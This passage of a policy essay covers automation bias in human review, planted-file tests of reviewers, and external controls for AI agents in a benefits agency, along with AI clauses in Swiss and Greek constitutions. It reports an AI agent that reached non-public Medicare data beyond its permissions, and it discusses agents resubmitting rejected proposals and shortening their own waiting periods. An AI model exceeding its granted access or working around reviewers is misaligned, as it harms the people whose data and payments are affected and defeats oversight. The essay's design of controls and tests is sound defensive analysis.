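These studies date from before 2025, and most tested software older than today's language models. More recent hiring experiments suggest that the problem persists. At the University of Washington, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and club memberships hinted at their race. The participants' choices reflected the bias in the recommendations (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). The rate in the headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow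 AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, may not hold in other workplaces, since people in a large European experiment followed the software far less often.

### Following advice selectively

In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers, most of them from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had earlier asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed.

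One group decided alone. A second group received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The warning evidently did not protect the applicants, which casts doubt on rules that only require reviewers to be aware of automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

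Still, when the software clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either system, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. The generic AI could change the overall result even so, because a small effect in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices.

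People may also accept advice only when it suits them, which in public administration is called selective adherence. For example, an official who thinks foreigners often cheat might not read the file before approving the software's proposal to stop a foreign claimant's benefit, but might read it closely when the claimant reminds him of his neighbour. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc examined selective adherence together with automation bias in a 2023 article, which Gaudeul and colleagues list among several works on how reliance on AI depends on what people already believe.

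The European experiment gives this idea mixed support. The professionals' preferences influenced their choices, but no more with AI than without it. Yet Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their preferences and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. The first finding seems safer to rely on. Either way, software that treats everyone equally does not guarantee equal treatment if a person can overrule it.

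### Adding a person to better software

The largest body of evidence compares the performance of people, AI and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as a reviewer does when she approves or rejects an action.

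The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (−0.54). Two tasks from a single study show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |
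| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust software that does it. This would be a problem for human oversight, because authorities usually buy software that outperforms their staff at a task and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone. These figures are provisional because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a diagnosis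 study in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of what reviewers are there to do, so the software being more accurate is not enough reason to remove them. If the agency's software is right about 97% of the payments it proposes to stop, a reviewer who approves everything is also 97% accurate but protects none of the people whose payments are wrongly stopped. The hotel figures have the same limitation. The AI got 27 of every 100 reviews wrong, and people working with it got 31 wrong. They might have corrected 10 of its mistakes and spoiled 14 of its right answers, or corrected none and spoiled 4. The totals don't show which happened, and the difference matters a great deal to a person whose rights are at stake.

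### Where review helps

The bird photographs suggest that review works best when the reviewer has information the software lacks. Green mentions a real example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software estimates the risk to children whom callers report as neglected or abused. An evaluation found that the staff who screened the calls overrode many of the software's errors. A benefits reviewer who reads the claimant's reply is in a similar position if the software's only input was the deposit.

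Giving people and software different parts of the work may help too. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had tried this, too few to show anything. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the link. At the agency, the software could check whether a deposit appears in the claimant's declaration, and the reviewer could decide whether to believe the claimant's explanation.

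According to the research Green cites, training reduces some forms of automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the system.

An independent first judgement looks more promising. The reviewer reads the file and notes a preliminary decision before she sees the software's recommendation. Green cites two studies in which this kind of prompt improved the results. But if the agency's reviewers receive only files in which the software recommends stopping a payment, they know the recommendation before they open the file. To make the first judgement independent, the agency would have to mix in files the software had not flagged. This would take more reviewing time but would also reveal some of the cases the software missed.

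Some authorities make staff write down their reasons for every override and get a supervisor's approval. Green listed this in 2021 among the measures researchers still had to evaluate, so there is little evidence on whether it works. Requiring written reasons only for overrides will probably discourage them, so an agency that wants written reasons should also require them when staff approve the system's decisions.

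Studies differ on whether explanations from an AI help the people using it. Green found that explanations did not help people use algorithms and sometimes made them trust wrong advice, and the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. The 2026 analysis found that AI assistance improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations. These results are compatible, because if an explanation makes people follow the AI more often and the AI is usually right, their average performance rises even if they miss more of its mistakes.

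### From a checklist to a test

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether an authority or company meets the AI Act's oversight duties. An auditor can work through a checklist, which might include whether the overseer has had adequate training and knows about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can have overseers work with the system for a set period and observe whether they notice and correct wrong outputs.

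A checklist takes little effort to apply, but an oversight arrangement can pass it and still fail to stop wrongful decisions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the power to change the result, so an auditor could have ticked the item for override power. But according to the EDPS, the advisers had too much work and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

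Experiments are expensive and need people who know how to run them. Results from one office may not apply to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. For actions that affect constitutional rights, the checklist should count only as evidence against the authority. If reviewers cannot open the claimant's letter, control is missing and no experiment is needed to show it, but passing every item on the checklist shows only that the arrangement is worth testing.

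Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure oversight by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm. They distinguish three levels of ambition: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving a better result together than either could alone. A constitutional rule about individual decisions needs the second level, error detection, because better average performance by people and software together does not help a claimant whose payment the agency wrongly stopped.

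Official guidance already contains a rough version of such a test. *Human review*, part of an audit guide from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to set a sample size and an acceptable error rate, and to log every override with its reasons. It also suggests optional "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

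### Planting wrongful files

The benefits agency can measure its reviewers' catch rate in a similar way. It can secretly add files to their queue in which the proposed decision to stop payment is wrong, then count how many of those decisions the reviewers reject.

The test requires files with a known right answer, so it does not work where experts disagree on that answer, as they may about taking a child into care. Cases that claimants won on appeal are a good source, once the agency has changed the names and details. These cover only mistakes that somebody contested, so the agency should add errors that its own auditors have found. The planted files must look like all the others, and no real person's payment may depend on them. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. Someone outside the unit should choose the files, because a manager who wants a good result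 could pick easy ones.

Suppose the fully staffed agency, with 50 reviewers, plants 200 wrongful files over a month, and the reviewers reject 80. The catch rate is 80 ÷ 200 = 40%. Since 200 files are only a sample, the true rate may be somewhat higher or lower. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200) = 0.40 ± 0.07,

or about 33% to 47%. This is slightly too optimistic, because the formula treats the 200 results as independent, whereas each reviewer handled about four of the files and a careless one may have missed all of hers. With so few files per person, the test also says little about any individual reviewer. It measures the arrangement.

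To find out how many people this affects, the agency needs to know how often its software is wrong. It can take a random sample of 1,000 proposed stops before the reviewers see them and have specialists investigate each one thoroughly, including by asking the claimant. If they find 30 wrongful proposals, the rate is 3%. At that rate, 1,800 of the 60,000 stops the software proposes each month are wrongful. The reviewers catch 40% of these, or 720, and the other 1,080 go through.

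The 3% is uncertain, because a sample of 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 2% to 4%. Even if the catch rate is exactly 40%, between 720 and 1,440 wrongful stops could go through each month. Across this range, most people whose money is wrongly stopped still lose it despite the review.

Planted files can also reveal selective adherence. The agency could give half of them foreign surnames and the other half local ones, with the same kinds of error in both. If reviewers catch 50 of the 100 files with local surnames but only 30 of the 100 with foreign ones, the overall rate is still 40%, but people with foreign surnames are less protected. The difference of 20 percentage points has an interval of about 7 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

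### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

Authorities often point to how many of the software's proposals their staff reject, because they can read this override rate off a log. Suppose the agency's reviewers reject 1,800 proposals a month, or 3%. That is exactly the number of wrongful proposals, so the review might seem perfect. But three very different groups of reviewers could produce the same log:

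| Reviewers | Wrongful stops rejected | Rightful stops rejected | Wrongful stops that go through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make no mistakes | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch 40%, as at the agency | 720 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Reject 3% of files at random | 54 | 1,746 | 1,746 |

A higher override rate isn't necessarily better, either. Some official guidance that Green reviewed treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is really automated. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a target override rate would be harmful, because staff with accurate software could meet it only by rejecting correct proposals. Reviewers of airline passenger data in the EU rejected at least five out of six matches, which is better evidence of how accurate the matching was than of how many errors the reviewers missed. Green advises improving software that needs so many overrides,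 or no longer using it.

An overall rate can also hide differences between kinds of decision. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the British regulator ICO, reports that some employers' managers properly considered the candidates whom recruitment software had scored highly, but rejected the low-scoring ones with a click. A rate calculated across all their decisions would hide the fact that the low-scoring candidates, who needed human consideration, got none.

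### Counting the rightful actions that reviewers block

The catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejects every proposal has a catch rate of 100%. A reviewer who tosses a coin for each file catches 50% of the wrongful stops, more than the agency's staff do, but also blocks 29,100 of the 58,200 rightful ones. The agency must therefore report how many rightful stops its reviewers block.

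The agency can use the log and the catch rate to estimate how often reviewers stop rightful actions. If the reviewers reject 1,800 proposals and 720 of these are wrongful, they wrongly stopped the other 1,080, or about 1.9% of all rightful proposals. To check this figure, the agency can also plant 400 rightful files, of which the reviewers should reject 7 or 8. If they reject 40, either the planted files look suspicious or one of the other estimates is wrong.

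On these figures, review increases the total number of mistakes from 1,800 a month, all wrongful stops, to 2,160, made up of 1,080 wrongful stops and 1,080 wrongly continued payments. Huq's objection to human appeals, which he illustrated with an invented housing tool, had the same form and can be answered in the same way. The reviewers prevent 720 wrongful stops but continue 1,080 payments to people who are not entitled to them. This is worthwhile if a wrongful stop is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongly continued payment. A wrongful stop is surely that much worse when it can lead to an eviction and the agency can correct an overpayment the next month.

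The balance can be different for detentions, because a mistaken release may endanger someone else. The authority should publish both numbers and explain how it weighs them, so that others can dispute the weighting.

### Comparing two ways of reviewing

If the catch rate is 40%, the agency knows that its review is poor but not why. The reviewers may be deferring to the software, or the files may lack the information they need. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

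The agency randomly divides its 50 reviewers into two groups. One group works as before. The other receives a mixed queue, in which the software has flagged only some of the files, and records a preliminary decision before seeing any recommendation. Each group receives 200 planted wrongful files. Suppose the first group again catches 80 and the second catches 110. The difference is 15 percentage points, with an interval of about 5 to 25. Of 1,800 wrongful proposals a month, the new method would stop about 270 more than the old one. Before adopting it, the agency should check whether the second group also blocked more rightful stops and how much longer it took over each file. If the second group catches no more than the first, deference to the software is probably not the main problem, and the agency should examine the evidence in the files and the reviewers' training.

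Reviewers would also benefit from the results. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An official who approves a wrongful stop usually hears nothing more about it, but after a test the agency can show her which planted files she missed and which documents should have made her hesitate.

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR guidelines set a minimum catch rate, and a single figure for every kind of action would make little sense. But an authority should set its own minimum before the test, since Langer and colleagues warn that almost any arrangement can look like the best possible one in hindsight. The lower end of the interval should meet the minimum, so that reviewers don't pass because of a lucky sample. With a minimum of 80% and 200 planted files, reviewers would have to catch about 172 to pass.

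Green would go further and require an agency to show that the oversight works, and then get public approval, before it may use the software. The benefits agency could test the oversight by running the software on old cases for a month, with real reviewers and planted files but without stopping anyone's payment. It would have to repeat the test after every major update, because reviewers who have learned to spot loans mistaken for wages may not notice when the software starts to confuse two people with the same name.

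## Building the limits into AI systems that act on their own

A reviewer who approves stopping a claimant's benefits considers one file and one decision, but an AI agent may make that decision without any person reviewing it. An agent is a model that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as a web browser, a database or an email account. If an official tells an agent to settle an overdue case, it might take 40 steps to read the file, search tax records, write to an employer and update the claimant's record. The official approves the task before anyone knows what the steps will be, and she sees only the result.

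Having a person approve every step is hardly practical. At 30 seconds a step, a case with 40 steps would take 20 minutes to review, so the hypothetical benefits agency with 60,000 cases a month would need 167 reviewers instead of 50. Most of the steps they approved would be trivial, such as opening a document, and they would soon click without looking. The designers therefore have to identify the few steps that can limit someone's rights and make sure the agent cannot take them alone.

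### An act that nobody approved

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened files it had no permission to see. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

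OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, so the case is not an established privacy breach. A constitutional rule should still cover opening non-public health files, because nobody can be sure what they contain before opening them.

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Someone had set the research task, but nothing suggests that anyone approved the hack.

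The incident also stayed hidden for 83 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, the company notified the Australian agency responsible for Medicare by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

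A ministry bound by the constitutional rule could not defend such an act by pointing out that the original task was harmless.

### Listing what the agent may do

Suppose the benefits agency introduces an AI agent that handles cases and may write letters but not stop payments. Its designers first list everything the agent could do with its tools. They then mark the kinds of action that affect people's rights, since nobody can know in advance which individual actions will turn out to be unlawful.

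| Action | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- |
| Read the file of the claimant whose case is open | Act alone |
| Ask a claimant for information by letter | Act alone, but the letter waits overnight |
| Search a claimant's bank records | Act only after a person approves |
| Demand repayment by letter | Act only after a person approves |
| Record that a claimant did not reply | Act only after a person approves, if the record triggers a stop |
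| Stop, reduce or delay a payment | Act only after a person approves |
| Change its own permissions or records | Never |

An agent can stop someone's payments through a seemingly routine step, such as recording that the person did not reply, if the payment system automatically stops paying everyone with that entry. The Australian cancellations happened in much the same way. Designers therefore have to trace each action through every connected system to learn how it affects the person.

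*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) instead sorts tasks by risk. AI would decide alone on low-risk routine work such as data entry, need supervision when the risk is moderate, and leave the final decision to a human when the risk is high. This is a workable starting point, but entering the missing reply could be classed as low-risk because it is data entry.

If the agency skips the list, the agent can do anything its tools allow, and the agency may discover what that includes only after someone has lost money.

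### Withholding the credentials

Other computer systems usually require a credential, such as a password or a digital key, before they carry out a request. The agency gives its agent credentials for sending letters and reading the open file, but none for the payment system. If the agent concludes that a payment should stop and sends a command to stop it, the payment system rejects the command. The agent should not have access to any new tool until someone decides to grant it.

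Without this step, the agency has only told the agent not to stop payments. The agent will probably comply most of the time, but if it misunderstands the instruction even once, it can leave a claimant unable to pay her rent.

Withholding credentials helps only if the systems that require them are secure. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare files without authorisation. The agency should therefore have specialists test whether an agent can get past the payment system's controls, and connect its agent only to the systems on the list.

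The agent might also stop a claimant's money indirectly, for example by emailing the payments office to request it. A busy clerk might assume that a reviewer had already agreed. Staff and other agents must refuse any such request unless it comes with a valid approval.

### Approving one action at a time

Suppose tax records show that a claimant has started work at a bakery. On 2 March, the agent writes to her and asks for an explanation by the 16th. She does not answer, so the agent proposes to stop her payment from 1 April.

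A named reviewer now has to decide. She needs the original tax record and letter as well as the agent's summary, because the agent chose which documents to read and may have missed an important one. Older software gave the reviewer a score that she could check against the file, but an agent may have put the file together itself. A list of what the agent searched and which documents it did not open would help her notice gaps.

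The reviewer checks that the letter went to the right address, approves the stop and records her reasons. The payment system then issues a permission for this claimant, this action and this date. The agent cannot use the permission for anyone else, and it lapses if the agent changes the date.

If the agency did not require separate approval for each stop, an official could tell the agent to "close all overdue cases" and so approve stops for hundreds of people she had never heard of.

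Unlike most ordinary software, an agent trying to finish a case might also resubmit a rejected proposal, perhaps to a different reviewer. Suppose each reviewer independently rejects a wrongful stop 80% of the time. If the agent may try three times, the chance that all three reviewers reject it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so almost half of these wrongful stops would get through. A rejection must therefore be final until there is new evidence. Liu and Xu similarly argue that a doctor's correction of an AI diagnosis must take effect and that no algorithm may overrule it.

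### Delaying, recording and undoing

The stop does not take effect until 1 April. On 24 March, the agency receives a letter from the claimant, who has been in hospital, and proof that her job at the bakery lasted only two weeks. The new evidence cancels the permission, she receives her April payment as usual, and the reviewer looks at the case again. If the stop had taken effect on the day it was approved, the letter would have arrived too late to prevent the loss.

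The payment system has to enforce the delay, because an agent that controlled its own waiting period could shorten it. The delay must also be long enough for a person to notice a problem and act. The agency holds letters overnight for the same reason. If the agent normally writes about 2,000 a day and a supervisor finds 9,000 in the queue one morning, she can investigate before any are sent.

A log should record every step the agent takes, including requests that other systems refused. Those systems should write the log themselves and keep it where the agent can't alter it. An outside auditor should be able to read the whole log, but a claimant should see only the part about her own case, because the rest contains other people's data. Without such a log, the claimant may be unable to prove that she sent her letter on time or that nobody opened it.

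A record is of little use if nobody looks at it. OpenAI's records included the June incident, but the company took weeks to find it, and the Australian authorities depended on the company to tell them. The agency and its outside auditor should both get an alert the same day an AI system at the agency attempts a forbidden action.

The agent's reasoning may also be worth recording. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people need to understand the reasons for an agent's decision to contest it or assign liability. But an agent's explanation of a step may be wrong even when the log is accurate, so the explanation should not replace the log.

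Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent and undo what it has done. Otherwise, a supervisor who finds 9,000 letters about to go out could not stop them. Stopping the agent means withdrawing all its credentials, cancelling its pending actions and halting any other agents it has started. Benefit payments must continue in the meantime so that people don't lose money because of the stop.

To undo the agent's actions, the agency needs a copy of each record as it was before the agent changed it. If a faulty update makes the agent misread dates in 400 cases, the agency can then restore all 400 at once. Without these copies, it would have to reconstruct each case separately, probably after a complaint. Restoring the records does not undo every effect. A claimant may already have read a frightening letter, though a prompt correction may keep her from acting on it.

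### Limits outside the model and limits trained into it

These measures all work outside the model, so they apply even if it misunderstands or ignores its instructions. An auditor can check them by sending the payment system 1,000 unauthorized stop requests. The system should carry out none of them, whichever model the agency uses.

However, external limits cover only the actions that someone thought to list and the systems that the agency controls. It is also hard to use them to check what a letter says. For example, the agent might wrongly suggest in a letter to a claimant that an appeal is hopeless. If she gives up, the agent has in effect ended her benefit with a tool it was allowed to use.

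Training can teach a model not to mislead people, even in situations its developers never imagined. Shany would go further and write the law of armed conflict into the document that guides Claude's behaviour. Before recommending an attack, the model would then have to point out duties such as verifying the target in real time.

But trained limits are hard to rely on. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want to train agents to obey the law, but they concede in *Law-Following AI* that current methods give no strong guarantee and often fail in the most advanced models. A developer may also run a version without the usual safeguards, as OpenAI did in June.

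A government that dislikes a model's limits can also switch to another supplier. Shany reports that the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department signed a contract with OpenAI for substitute systems. Here the company refused rather than the model, but a government could just as easily replace a model that refused.

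The constitutional ban should therefore rest on external limits, which an authority can demonstrate to a court. Training is still a valuable second safeguard, especially against harmful uses of tools the agent is allowed to have.

### The proposal for law-following AI

External limits do not help much when the person who holds the credentials is breaking the law. To address this problem, O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* that agents should be loyal to the people who instruct them, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an unlawful order, and would also refuse to carry out a lawful order by unlawful means. The second refusal is more relevant to the Medicare incident, where the task itself was harmless.

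O'Keefe and colleagues contrast agents designed to obey the law with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principal (the person they act for) whenever they expect to get away with it. They want agents to read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, look up changes and consult lawyers in hard cases, whereas earlier proposals mostly had programmers translate a few legal rules into code. The law would impose duties on agents directly, without giving them rights or making them legal persons.

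O'Keefe and colleagues would not require an agent to obey every law perfectly. They care most about constitutional law, the core of criminal law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm, and are unsure which other laws to include. They are most confident about government, where they want agents to pass a test of law-following before an authority may use them. They also suggest that courts could set aside official orders from agents that are not law-following.

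One of their reasons comes from the law on people who act for others. An employee has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction and is personally liable if she follows one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent assessment of the proposal, calls this orthodox legal doctrine that can extend to artificial agents with some adjustments. Companies and governments are artificial too, and the law already builds obedience to the law into them. For example, people may form a company only for lawful purposes, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders.

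Another reason is that the threat of punishment restrains officials but not software. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prisoner who needs a daily medicine to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. To punish him for disrespect, a warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent running the prison does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the state is immune and the medical staff were deceived.

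Under the constitutional rule, the AI warden could not order medicine withheld without a human who had real control and answered for the decision, because withholding it affects a prisoner's rights. But if that human wanted to hurt the prisoner, requiring her approval would not protect him, whereas a law-following agent would still refuse to help her. Human control mainly guards against mistakes by the machine, while law-following mainly guards against abuse by the person in charge of it.

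The difference matters most on a large scale. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and some of them may refuse to cooperate. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that obedient agents would remove this obstacle. But they are sceptical of banning agents from government, because agents could improve public services and may be needed to monitor other AI systems, and because they expect foreign rivals to use agents.

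They prefer the law to moral values chosen by a developer because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about them. This is a strong argument in a functioning democracy. But where a government has written its abuses into law, an agent will follow that law unless a constitution overrides it.

### Contested law and a machine that refuses

A law-following agent has to decide that an order is unlawful before refusing it, and lawyers often disagree about that. If the agent relies on its own interpretation, it may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them in thousands of cases. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, as long as the prediction does not depend on bribed judges or hidden evidence. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court, so the agent may have little to base a prediction on.

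The Australian amendment that changed "must" to "may" is an example. A law-following agent might have read the new statute, noticed that nobody was considering whether cancellation was the right response, and refused to cancel, which would have protected 964 people. But if the department's lawyers had insisted that the old procedure satisfied the new wording, the agent would have had to follow its own reading of the statute over that of the officials it worked for.

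The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring AI agents to disregard some of these interpretations would intrude on that power. They also worry about power shifting to the courts, because a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest having a randomly chosen panel of judges hear such cases first.

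Participants at the 2025 workshop in Cambridge raised further objections. According to the proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues, automated compliance comes close to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. If claimants must report every gift, a caseworker will probably overlook 20 from a grandmother, while a strict agent might propose to stop the payment. An agent could also learn to refuse unfairly. If it has learned that men commit more violent crimes, it might refuse a man's request but carry out the same request for a woman.

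Existing laws may also be too weak for software. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act can be harmless when a human does it but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. An official may break no law by reading one claimant's public posts, but an agent that reads a million claimants' posts every night has created a surveillance system. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that laws could often depend instead on the act and on whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

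The objection that a machine should not judge its principal is weaker if the machine can only refuse. An agent that considers an order unlawful should refuse it, explain why and pass the case to a person. It should not lock out the official who gave the order, report her to the police or carry out a different plan. If she still thinks the order is lawful, she can carry it out herself and answer for it.

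With these limits, a dishonest official can still do limited harm, but she can no longer do it thousands of times with one command. If every AI agent refused an unlawful order to stop 60,000 payments in a month, she would need about 50 people to process the files, and any of them could refuse or alert a journalist.

However, refusal can also do harm. If the benefits agent refuses to stop a payment, the claimant keeps her money, but if it refuses to make one because it assesses her as ineligible, she goes without. That second refusal is itself a rights-affecting action, and the agency should keep paying her until a person has decided whether she is entitled to the money.

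## Writing the constitutional clause

Two Swiss cantons have written digital rights into their constitutions, a third canton has voted on a right not to be judged by a machine, and Greece is considering a clause on AI. None of these texts contains the full rule on human control, though one rejected proposal came close.

To compare them, imagine a woman whose housing allowance stops because the authority's software has classified her income as too high. No official has looked at her case, and she wants a court to order an official to review it.

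### Digital integrity in Geneva and Neuchâtel

Article 21a of Geneva's cantonal constitution, added on 18 June 2023, gives everyone a right to "digital integrity". This includes protection against abusive processing of data about a person's digital life, security in the digital space, a right to be forgotten and a right to an offline life.

Neuchâtel's parliament, the Grand Conseil, modelled its article on Geneva's after starting from a more ambitious draft by the Socialist group. Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel's *Rapport de la commission législative au Grand Conseil* (2024) reproduces that draft, which included a right not to be watched, measured or analysed and protection against any use of personal data without consent. The committee preferred Geneva's wording, which it found more precise, and dropped both protections. Parliament adopted the new Article 10a at first reading in April 2024,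 in the form recorded in Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel's *Décret modifiant la Constitution de la République et Canton de Neuchâtel* (2024). Later that year, 91.51% of voters approved it.

Taken literally, a right not to be analysed would stop a tax office from checking a tax return, so courts would have had to invent exceptions. But the right would have given the woman an argument against software that assesses her income. Under Article 10a, she must show that the processing was abusive, for instance because the software used somebody else's salary. If it used her own salary but applied a rule too rigidly, she would probably lose.

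The right to an offline life might help her more. The committee explained that this right includes access to human contact within the administration, so a court could order the authority to let her speak to an official. But the official could still tell her that he cannot change the software's result. The committee also noted that the article does not directly cover AI. It expected the article to have no effect on the canton's staff, whereas a rule that made officials examine such cases would certainly require staff.

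### Zurich's right not to be judged by a machine

A citizens' initiative in Zurich went further and demanded six rights, including a right not to be judged by a machine. Kantonsrat Zürich's *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden* (2025), a committee report to the cantonal parliament, lists all six.

With that wording, the woman would have had a strong case, because the software had judged whether she qualified. But the wording fits other cases badly. It would cover a machine that marks a multiple-choice exam, but might not cover software that freezes the wrong account after a technical fault, since that software may not have judged anyone. The initiative also contained no exceptions, although Swiss courts generally accept limits on fundamental rights that are proportionate, serve a public interest and have a basis in law.

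The committee sympathised with the initiative but found it too absolute. It also thought the initiative might succeed, as a similar one had in Geneva, so it voted 8 to 7 to offer voters a milder counter-proposal. This kept the right not to be watched, measured and analysed, but only in principle and only where this was done permanently. It replaced the right not to be judged by a machine with a rule that a natural person, not an algorithm alone, would generally have to make decisions that restrict constitutional rights.

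This is the closest any of the texts comes to requiring human control. It applies to every decision that restricts a right, whether lawful or not, and the term "natural person" excludes companies. But "as a rule" leaves open who may make exceptions and for what reasons. A court could have asked the authority why the woman's case was an exception, and it might have answered that it has 60,000 such cases a month. It could also have argued that the algorithm did not decide alone because a clerk had signed the result.

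The canton could still have fixed these weaknesses, because both texts were general proposals and a yes vote would have required it to draft the actual amendment.

The parliament rejected the initiative by 170 votes to 5 and backed the counter-proposal by 100 to 75, while the cantonal government opposed both, according to University of Fribourg's *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025* (2025). Voters rejected both texts on 30 November 2025, as officially recorded in Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse* (2025). Each text combined the rule about human decisions with several other demands, such as access to public services without a computer. Because nobody could vote on the rule separately, the result does not show that people in Zurich want software to decide about their rights.

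### The Greek proposal

In May 2026, the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, presented a proposed constitutional clause on AI. In the English version published by the Associated Press (2026), AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society" in a way that reduces its risks and realises its advantages. His party, New Democracy, formally submitted the clause in June with more than thirty other proposals.

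Amending the Greek constitution requires the approval of two successive parliaments. The first decides which provisions need revision, and the next, after an election, decides their new wording. If at least 180 of the 300 members support a revision in the first parliament, 151 votes are enough in the next. If only 151 to 179 support it, the next parliament needs 180, as Newsit's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) explains.

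Newsbeast's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* reports that on 27 July 2026, 161 members voted for the AI clause, 94 voted against and 39 voted "present", a form of abstention. It gives the result of the required second vote in September as 161 for, 95 against and 37 "present". The clause has therefore passed the first stage, but the next parliament needs 180 votes to adopt it.

Proto Thema's *Συνταγματική αναθεώρηση* reports that the opposition party PASOK voted "present" on 15 provisions it views favourably, including the AI clause. PASOK withheld its yes votes because it feared that 180 votes now would let the next majority choose the wording alone. The wording is therefore still open, and the next parliament could make the clause much more demanding.

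*Greece is revising its constitution* (Mareta, 2026) criticises the whole revision as an attempt to write the governing party's programme into the constitution. This objection has less force against the AI clause, because the clause would commit a future government to very little.

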